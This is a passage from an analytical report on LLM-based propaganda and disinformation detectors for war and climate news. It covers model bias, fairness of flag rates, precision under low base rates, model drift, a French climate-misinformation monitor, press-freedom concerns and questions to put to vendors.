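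The experiment by Salnikov and colleagues is closer to classification, because the LLMs had to judge texts they were given. When the views had no country names next to them, GPT-4o mini preferred the American view to the Chinese one in 81% of cases. GigaChat-Max, a Russian model, preferred the American view to the Chinese one in 71% of cases and to the Soviet one in 64%. Qwen2.5 72B, from China, chose the American view in 31% of cases and the Chinese view in 21%, and otherwise chose both or neither. Again, a model's country of origin did not reliably predict which country's view it preferred.

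Asking the models to be unbiased had little effect, and GPT-4o mini's preference for the American view rose to 83%. Telling it to answer as a Chinese patriot made it choose the Chinese view in 95% of cases. Developers should therefore be careful with prompts that give the model an identity, such as "You are a Ukrainian fact-checker", and rerun the tests after changing one.

The SWARM results come from LLMs used as classifiers. If Chinese models were lenient towards Moscow, they should have missed more of the pages that support pro-Kremlin narratives. The two Qwen2.5 models found about as many of these pages as GPT-5-nano did, and wrongly flagged more pages. This probably reflects weaker models more than political bias, but it is evidence against leniency.

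Replacing the English translation with the original text changed each model's overall F1 by at most 0.02. Two sets of answers can have the same F1 and still flag different pages, so a developer should also compare the answers page by page. Because all 20 narratives in the dataset are pro-Kremlin, a developer can't use it to test whether the models overlook exaggerations by Ukraine or its allies.

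On climate change, Kamińska and Klynina cite research that found political skews in what LLMs associate with climate questions, but this research also doesn't measure labelling. Labelling bias is easy to test directly with the label "Criticism of national governments", because it covers both complaints that governments do too little about climate change and complaints that they do too much. A developer could write a hundred pairs of paragraphs that differ only in which complaint they make. If an LLM labels the "too much" version as criticism much more often than the "too little" version, it is treating "too little" complaints as ordinary news.

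### Whether both sides should get the same number of flags

Suppose a detector flags pro-Russian outlets nearly twice as often as pro-Ukrainian ones. People disagree about whether this is a fault.

One view is that a detector should treat the same rhetoric alike, whoever uses it. Solopova and colleagues write that both sides use propaganda, with Russian-backed media justifying the war and playing down its harm, and Ukrainian war propaganda ridiculing Russian forces, inciting hatred of Russians in general or presenting the fighting too optimistically. Yet their classifier learned to treat everything from pro-Ukrainian outlets as non-propaganda, because the training articles were labelled by outlet. Leite and colleagues deliberately exclude pro-Western disinformation. Readers who distrust the West will easily dismiss a detector that flags only one side's propaganda.

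The opposing view is that equal flag rates would be a false balance. If one government runs a large disinformation campaign and its opponents don't, a correct detector will flag that government's outlets more often. Forcing the rates to be equal would mean missing real cases on one side or flagging false ones on the other. Human coders found support for pro-Kremlin narratives on 36% of the Russian-language pages in SWARM, 20% of the English ones and 8% of the Hindi ones, so a detector that flagged all three equally often would be wrong.

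Both views can be right, because the first is about the rule and the second about the outcome. An even-handed rule can produce very unequal flag rates. Unfortunately, so can a biased one. In this invented example, each side has 1,000 articles and people have checked all of them:

| | Manipulative articles | Found by the detector | Other articles wrongly flagged | Total flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
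| Detector A, pro-Russian outlets | 300 | 240 (80%) | 70 (10%) | 310 |
| Detector A, pro-Ukrainian outlets | 100 | 80 (80%) | 90 (10%) | 170 |
| Detector B, pro-Russian outlets | 200 | 180 (90%) | 130 (16%) | 310 |
| Detector B, pro-Ukrainian outlets | 200 | 120 (60%) | 50 (6%) | 170 |

The two detectors produce the same totals, which are higher for one side than the other. Detector A makes mistakes at the same rate on both sides, so its totals reflect a real difference. Detector B's totals differ because it flags one side more readily, even though both sides are equally manipulative. Telling these cases apart requires human labels for each side.

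Tonneau and colleagues recommend correcting estimates of how common propaganda is for the classifier's errors. A simple correction is

true share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false alarm rate)

For detector A and the pro-Russian outlets, this gives (0.31 − 0.10) ÷ (0.80 − 0.10), or 30%, which is correct. But the error rates have to be measured on articles from the same side as those being corrected. With detector B's error rates averaged across both sides, the formula gives 31% for the pro-Russian outlets and 9% for the pro-Ukrainian ones, when the true figure is 20% for each. The correction would then make a biased result look more trustworthy.

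Even detector A isn't fair in every sense. Its flags are right 77% of the time on pro-Russian articles but only 47% of the time on pro-Ukrainian ones. Any imperfect detector with equal error rates would show such a gap, because a smaller share of the pro-Ukrainian articles is manipulative. Equal error rates matter more for comparing the two sides, but an editor deciding what to do about a single flag needs to know how often flags on that side are right.

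Error rates can differ greatly between political camps. *Yesterday's News* (2024) tested misinformation detectors on publishers they hadn't seen. Among questionable sources, a left-wing bias multiplied the odds of a correct classification by about 0.29, and a right-wing bias by about 0.16. If a detector would otherwise be right about 80% of an outlet's articles, its accuracy would fall to 53% for a left-wing outlet and 39% for a right-wing one. Users would get worse results for right-wing outlets, but this doesn't prove that the detectors lean left, since those outlets may have differed more from the ones in the training data.

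The comparison also needs enough articles. With 100 non-manipulative articles on each side, a gap between false alarm rates of 10% and 16% could easily be due to chance, but with 1,000 on each side it almost certainly wouldn't be.

The human labels also have to be even-handed, or the comparison will repeat the annotators' bias. The list of labels must cover both sides' claims equally well, but the 2025 list has far fewer labels for claims that favour Ukraine and the West. Annotators shouldn't see the outlet's name. Some could also label articles with "Russia" and "Ukraine" swapped, as in the test for classifiers, to check whether the swap changes their judgements.

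## Deciding whether a system is fit for use on live news

The organisers of the 2025 shared task picked articles that were likely to contain the narratives on their lists. In live news any single narrative is rare, so a much larger share of a system's alerts will be false, even if its error rates stay the same.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a newsroom runs a detector on 10,000 articles, of which 300 carry a given narrative. The detector finds 80% of those 300 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,700. That makes 240 correct flags and 485 false ones, so about one flag in three is right. If 30 articles carried the narrative, about one flag in 22 would be right.

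These numbers are illustrative, but not pessimistic. In the test by Tonneau and colleagues, nearly three in four of GPT-5.4's flags were right, but 18% of the pages supported a pro-Kremlin narrative. If only 300 in 10,000 pages did, and the model had the same recall (69%) and false alarm rate (about 6%), only 28% of its flags would be right.

Changing the threshold exchanges one kind of error for the other, as in this invented example with the same 10,000 articles:

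| Threshold | Articles found | Articles missed | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 285 | 15 | 1,455 | 16% |
| Medium | 240 | 60 | 485 | 33% |
| High | 150 | 150 | 97 | 61% |

An investigator who must not miss a new campaign would choose the low threshold, and an editor with time to read only 250 articles would choose the high one.

*Mapping climate disinformation in French and Brazilian mainstream media* (Data For Good, QuotaClimat and Science Feedback, 2025) describes a French project that regularly uses a detector to find climate misinformation in news programmes on 18 television and radio channels. A program cuts the broadcasts into two-minute segments, about 120,000 a month, and a keyword search picks out the 20,000 to 25,000 that mention the climate. A fine-tuned GPT-4o mini then flags about 400 of these, and fact-checkers review every flagged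 segment. The three organisations report a recall of about 80% and a precision of 40%. They favoured recall because people check the flags anyway.

Those figures aren't quite consistent. At 400 flags a month, eight months would give 3,200 flags, and 40% of that is 1,280, but the fact-checkers confirmed only 529 cases. Either the model raised far fewer flags in some months, or its precision in use was closer to 17%. Either way, it wrongly flagged less than 2% of the climate segments, but most of its flags were wrong because only about four climate segments in 1,000 contained misinformation.

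The fact-checkers' reliability is also unclear. The organisations report a Cohen's kappa of 0.9 for a second check of 200 segments, and say the first fact-checker had labelled all of them misinformation. Kappa can't be above zero if one person gives every item the same label, so the sample must have been more mixed than they describe.

### What an error costs in each use

| Use | Cost of a false flag | Cost of a miss | Is the published accuracy good enough? |
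|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing coverage in bulk | A slightly wrong total | A slightly wrong total | For broad categories, with measured error rates |
| Sorting articles for an analyst | A few minutes' reading | The analyst may never see the article | Yes, if someone checks every flag |
| Warning readers | An honest article loses credibility | Readers may take silence for approval | Not without human review |
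| Removing or demoting content | Lawful reporting disappears | The claim keeps spreading | No |

Sorting articles for an analyst to read is the easiest use to defend. At the medium threshold, the analyst reads 725 articles and finds 240 that carry the narrative, compared with about 22 in 725 articles picked at random.

Individual errors matter least in bulk analysis, but together they can hide real differences. Suppose the narrative appears in 3% of one outlet's articles and 1% of another's. A detector with a 5% false alarm rate could flag 7.25% and 5.75%, making a threefold difference look small. Correcting for the detector's error rates recovers the true shares, but only if the team knows those rates precisely. If the team assumed a false alarm rate of 4%, it would estimate 4.3% and 2.3%.

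Suppose a publisher wants nine out of ten warnings to be right. If 300 of 10,000 articles are relevant and the system detects 80% of them, its false alarm rate would have to be below 0.3%, about a twentieth of GPT-5.4's rate. Newer models may get closer, but the publisher would need evidence from its own articles before relying on one.

Solopova and colleagues suggest using their classifier to moderate social media content, but also write that nobody can fully separate propaganda from neutral news in this war. One reason is that Western media rely heavily on Ukrainian official reports. This difficulty is a good argument against letting any such classifier remove articles by itself.

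### Bulk analysis of war coverage

*A Longitudinal, Multinational, and Multilingual Corpus of News Coverage* (Mohanty, Sabadyn and colleagues, 2026) presents DNIPRO, a corpus of 246,229 articles on the war from eleven outlets in five countries, covering February 2022 to August 2024. The outlets are TASS, Sputnik and Izvestia from Russia; Censor.net, the Kyiv Independent and European Pravda from Ukraine; Xinhua, Global Times and China Daily from China; CNN from the US; and the Financial Times from the UK. Three quarters of the articles are in English and the rest in Russian or Chinese. About two thirds come from the Russian outlets and only 4% from CNN and the Financial Times.

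The researchers translated every article into English and had Phi-4, a fairly small LLM, assign each one or more of nine topical frames, such as security, politics or morality. These frames are broader than narratives. Two experts then labelled 200 articles by hand and agreed on 86% of the yes-or-no decisions. On PABAK, a score equal to twice the proportion of agreement minus one, the experts averaged 0.71, and the average was 0.69 with Phi-4 included.

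PABAK can be high even when a model misses every instance of a rare frame. If 5% of articles have a moral frame, a model that never reports one still agrees with a perfect annotator 95% of the time and scores 0.90. Mohanty and colleagues conclude that moral framing is extremely rare in coverage of the war, but Phi-4 may have missed much of it. Their two experts disagreed about the moral frame in 13% of the sampled articles, so at least one of them saw it in at least that share.

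The main finding is that security dominates in every outlet and politics comes second, but this depends on some of the weaker labels. With Phi-4 included, agreement was 0.59 for security and 0.43 for politics. The ranking is probably right because security is so dominant in a corpus about a war, but small differences between outlets could be labelling errors. Some may also come from how the researchers collected the articles. They found the Chinese articles with keywords as broad as "Russia", which could partly explain why the economy is more prominent in them.

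Phi-4's confidence scores did not help identify the weak labels. Its confidence averaged 0.91, compared with 0.80 for the experts, and was higher than theirs for every frame, including those with poor agreement. Raising the threshold on such a score would remove few of the errors.

For four events, the researchers also examined individual claims, which GPT-3.5 labelled with some human checking. They found 273 articles on Bucha from 3 to 9 April 2022. Their examples include a TASS report of testimony from residents of Bucha and Mariupol that Ukrainian nationalists had committed torture, and a Censor.net report that eyewitnesses described systematic killings by the Russian army. Neither passage mentions the other side's version. Mohanty and colleagues conclude that outlets usually contradict each other by attributing the same events to different actors, and seldom rebut each other openly. They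 present this to show what the corpus can do, and give examples instead of counts. If the pattern holds more widely, a program that searches for explicit denials will miss most of the disagreement.

Between the first and last 15 days of the corpus, Russian coverage of Ukraine went from mildly negative to overwhelmingly hostile, and Chinese coverage from mildly favourable to mildly opposed. On 150 test sentences, Phi-4's labels matched those of each of two annotators 70% to 73% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 86% of the time. Errors on that scale are unlikely to explain the Russian change, but they could explain the Chinese one, as could a different mix of stories.

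### A comparable study of climate coverage

*Actors, Frames and Arguments* (Su, Pierrehumbert and Leippold, 2026) studied climate coverage by Dow Jones Newswire, a financial news service. The researchers selected 4,143 of 980,061 articles published between 2000 and 2023 and had Gemini 2.5 Flash identify who speaks in each article, how it frames the issue and what it argues. Before the Paris Agreement of 2015, articles mostly presented climate change as a risk and a regulatory burden. Afterwards, they increasingly presented it as an economic opportunity, and financial institutions became leading voices.

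The checks were more extensive than those for DNIPRO. Volunteers labelled 2,000 articles, and at least five people labelled each one. On 300 test articles, Gemini scored a macro F1 of 0.78 for frames with prompting, against 0.50 for an encoder fine-tuned on 1,400 articles. So prompting can beat fine-tuning when the categories are broad and the model is fairly recent.

The sample is the weaker part. Only 155 of the articles date from before 2008, and the researchers added articles that were hard for a preliminary model to classify. Including hard articles is a sensible way to test a system, but the share of each frame in the sample may then differ from its share in the full archive.

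### Investigating an AI-written campaign

In 2025, the French agency VIGINUM, which tracks foreign digital interference, and security researchers at Insikt Group exposed a pro-Russian network of websites that imitated news outlets. *Propaganda Forensics* (Icard, Vuichard and colleagues, 2026) compares 2,646 French articles from 84 of these sites, a collection named PROPAGIA, with 2,385 articles on similar topics from the publisher of the newspaper *Ouest-France*.

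The study used word lists to measure vagueness and subjectivity, counted quotations, and had several models rate how negative each part of an article was. It did not run a classifier for the usual 23 techniques. The campaign's articles were vaguer, more subjective and more negative than those in the ordinary press, and they became more negative towards the end. On average, 11% of their sentences contained quotations, compared with 32% in the ordinary press.

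The operators carelessly published one article that still contained a ten-point checklist in which the LLM confirmed that it had followed its instructions. The instructions included leaving out other media, condemning Emmanuel Macron and Volodymyr Zelensky, and writing positively about Putin. A search with another LLM found leftover instructions or similar traces on 50 of the 84 sites, though nobody checked that LLM's accuracy against human labels.

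Icard and colleagues argue that several of the measured differences match the checklist. For example, the instruction to leave out other media would help explain the lack of quotations, and the orders to condemn politicians would make the text more subjective. The match is loose, since a writer can quote a minister without mentioning another newspaper. The two collections also differ in several ways at once, since one is AI-written propaganda from fake sites and the other is human journalism from real newspapers.

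The measures helped to describe a campaign that others had already found. They quantified an impression of slanted writing, and the figures could be compared with the leaked instructions. The study doesn't test whether the same measures would identify an unknown propaganda site, and a vague, angry opinion column might well produce similar figures. A search for leftover instructions is easy to add to any monitoring system, although finding none doesn't prove that a person wrote the text.

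### How systems go out of date

The latest articles in the 2025 shared task are from 2024. Since then, officials have changed, new claims have spread, and people have applied old claims to new events. A model that has learned to associate certain names with certain roles will make more errors when those people change sides or leave office.

Evidence from related tasks suggests that the loss of accuracy over time can be large. According to *Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026), Stepanova and Ross found in 2023 that misinformation detectors did worse on later material than on a random split, with most of the drop in the rarer classes. *Zero-Training Temporal Drift Detection for Transformer Sentiment Models* (2025) reports that models classifying social media posts as positive or negative lost up to 23.4% of their accuracy at the height of the COVID-19 pandemic. A monitoring system may therefore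 be least reliable during a crisis, when its users need it most.

The list of labels also becomes outdated. Science Feedback's *2025 review of climate misinformation and environmental coverage in the French media* reports that claims that electric cars pollute more than petrol ones became more common in French broadcasts in late 2025, as the EU retreated from its planned ban on new combustion cars. The climate list of the 2025 shared task has no specific label for that claim, so at best it would be labelled as another controversy about green technologies.

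Science Feedback also found no new prominent narratives in the last four months of 2025 and concluded that climate disinformation consists more of repeated claims than of new ones. That may be true, but the detector was partly trained to recognise known claims, so it would be more likely to miss unfamiliar ones. The period had only 136 confirmed cases, and a claim had to appear at least eight times to count as a narrative. The detector's builders say that it needs retraining as new narratives emerge and that it is less stable on subjects such as air conditioning than on denial of the basic science.

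A team can measure ageing with a regular check, say every three months and after any major event:

1. Draw 200 recent flags at random and have two people label the articles without seeing the outlet or the system's answer. If 66 flags are right, precision is 33%, with a margin of about six or seven points either way.
2. Sample the unflagged articles too, or recall will remain unknown. In the first example, 60 of the 9,275 unflagged articles carry the narrative, so a random sample of 500 would contain about three. It is more efficient to take most of the sample from just below the threshold, some from the rest, and weight each article by the number it represents.
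3. Run the system on an old, unchanged test set. If that score has dropped, someone has changed the model or the software. If only the score on new articles has dropped, the news has probably moved away from the training data.
4. Collect the recurring claims that fit no label, revise the list and relabel older articles that the revision affects.
5. Retrain on old and new articles together, then test on articles published after all of them.

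### Who uses these systems

Researchers have offered public tools for years. *Proppy* (2019) monitored online news for propaganda in real time, and *Prta* (Da San Martino, Shaar and colleagues, 2020) described a site that highlighted persuasion techniques and compared their use across outlets. Muratov and colleagues name investigative journalists and fact-checkers among the intended users of FRaN-X. None of this shows that a newsroom relies on such a tool. Newer products often analyze social media posts instead of articles. One example is Arbiter, which the nonprofit lab SimPPL was testing in September 2026. It groups similar posts from eight platforms and extracts their claims for journalists (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI tool Arbiter tracks emerging disinformation*).

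The French climate monitor is the best-documented example of regular use. Its fact-checkers confirmed 665 cases in 2025, and its builders have extended the method to other countries. CAAD's *Private Outlets Broadcast More Climate Disinformation* reports 815 cases on 44 outlets in Brazil, Spain, France and Poland. France accounts for about four fifths of these, but the country counts are not directly comparable, because in 2025 the Brazilian model had no fine-tuning on local examples and its keyword filter was less complete than the French one. CAAD's *Climate Lies Going Unchallenged On German TV Nearly Once A Week* reports that the organisations left three months out of their German count because of poor data, and more monitoring projects should exclude such periods.

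### Objections about press freedom

In France a confirmed case can have legal consequences. The broadcasting regulator, Arcom, warned Sud Radio about statements that contradicted or played down the scientific consensus without enough challenge, as it explains in *"Bercoff dans tous ses états" broadcast on 25 March and 2 May 2024* (Arcom, 2024). A station that continues risks a formal notice and then a fine (Euronews, 2024). Arcom also fined the news channel CNews €80,000 over its treatment of migration and climate change, according to *French news channel fined for airing unchallenged negative views*, an article for the Free Speech Union (Attenborough, 2024). These decisions predate the detector's first published results, but the detector makes such cases much easier to find.

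Critics object that the state is starting to judge ideas. Electron Libre's *Pluralism of Opinions* argues that the regulator used to count politicians' airtime, a fairly objective task, and now examines the opinions themselves. When the regulator ordered CNews in June 2026 to offer a wider range of views, the channel called the order an unjustified infringement of free expression and editorial independence. The regulator replied that its job was to ensure that viewers heard a diversity of opinions, not to police them, as Internazionale's *French watchdog orders conservative news channel CNews to comply with pluralism rules* (2026) reports.

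That reply addresses balance, but not who decides whether a climate claim is false. Data For Good, QuotaClimat and Science Feedback answer this better than most builders of detectors. They count only statements that fact-checkers can test against scientific evidence, and exclude claims that a programme only reports or that someone rebuts in the same segment. They also publish their data and share many of the cases with the outlets before putting them online.

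Still, the same organisations want the regulator to be able to impose fines of up to 10% of turnover and to withdraw licences for systemic breaches. The French government co-finances the observatory that publishes their data. A broadcaster therefore has good reason to ask for an independent check of their figures, especially of what the detector misses at competing broadcasters, although these interests don't make the figures wrong. A regulator should treat a flag as a reason to watch the programme and never as evidence in itself. This applies even more strongly to the narrative labels of the 2025 shared task, which don't imply that a claim is false.

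### Questions for a vendor

A buyer or reviewer can learn a lot from the answers to these questions:

- What exactly does a flag mean? An article may promote a claim, report it or refute it, and the claim may be true.
- How many of the last 200 flags on ordinary news were right, and who checked them?
- How did you measure recall? A vendor whose staff have read only flagged articles doesn't know what the system misses.
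- How common was each narrative in your test set? Precision measured where half the articles carry a narrative says little about live news.
- What is the score for each label and language we need, and on how many examples?
- How do the error rates differ between outlets, countries and political camps, and what happens when you swap the names in a sentence?
- When did people write the newest training and test articles, and will you tell us before you change the model?
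- Can we open the articles behind every chart? In Editor and Publisher's *When AI spots a pattern in news coverage*, Jakub Leps of the software company Newsmatics warns that reprints of a single article in several papers can exaggerate a pattern. The system should therefore count such copies once, or at least mark them.
- Who reviews a flag before it reaches the public, and how can an outlet contest it?
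- May we test the system on a few hundred of our own recent articles, with labels you haven't seen? If the vendor refuses, the buyer should look elsewhere.
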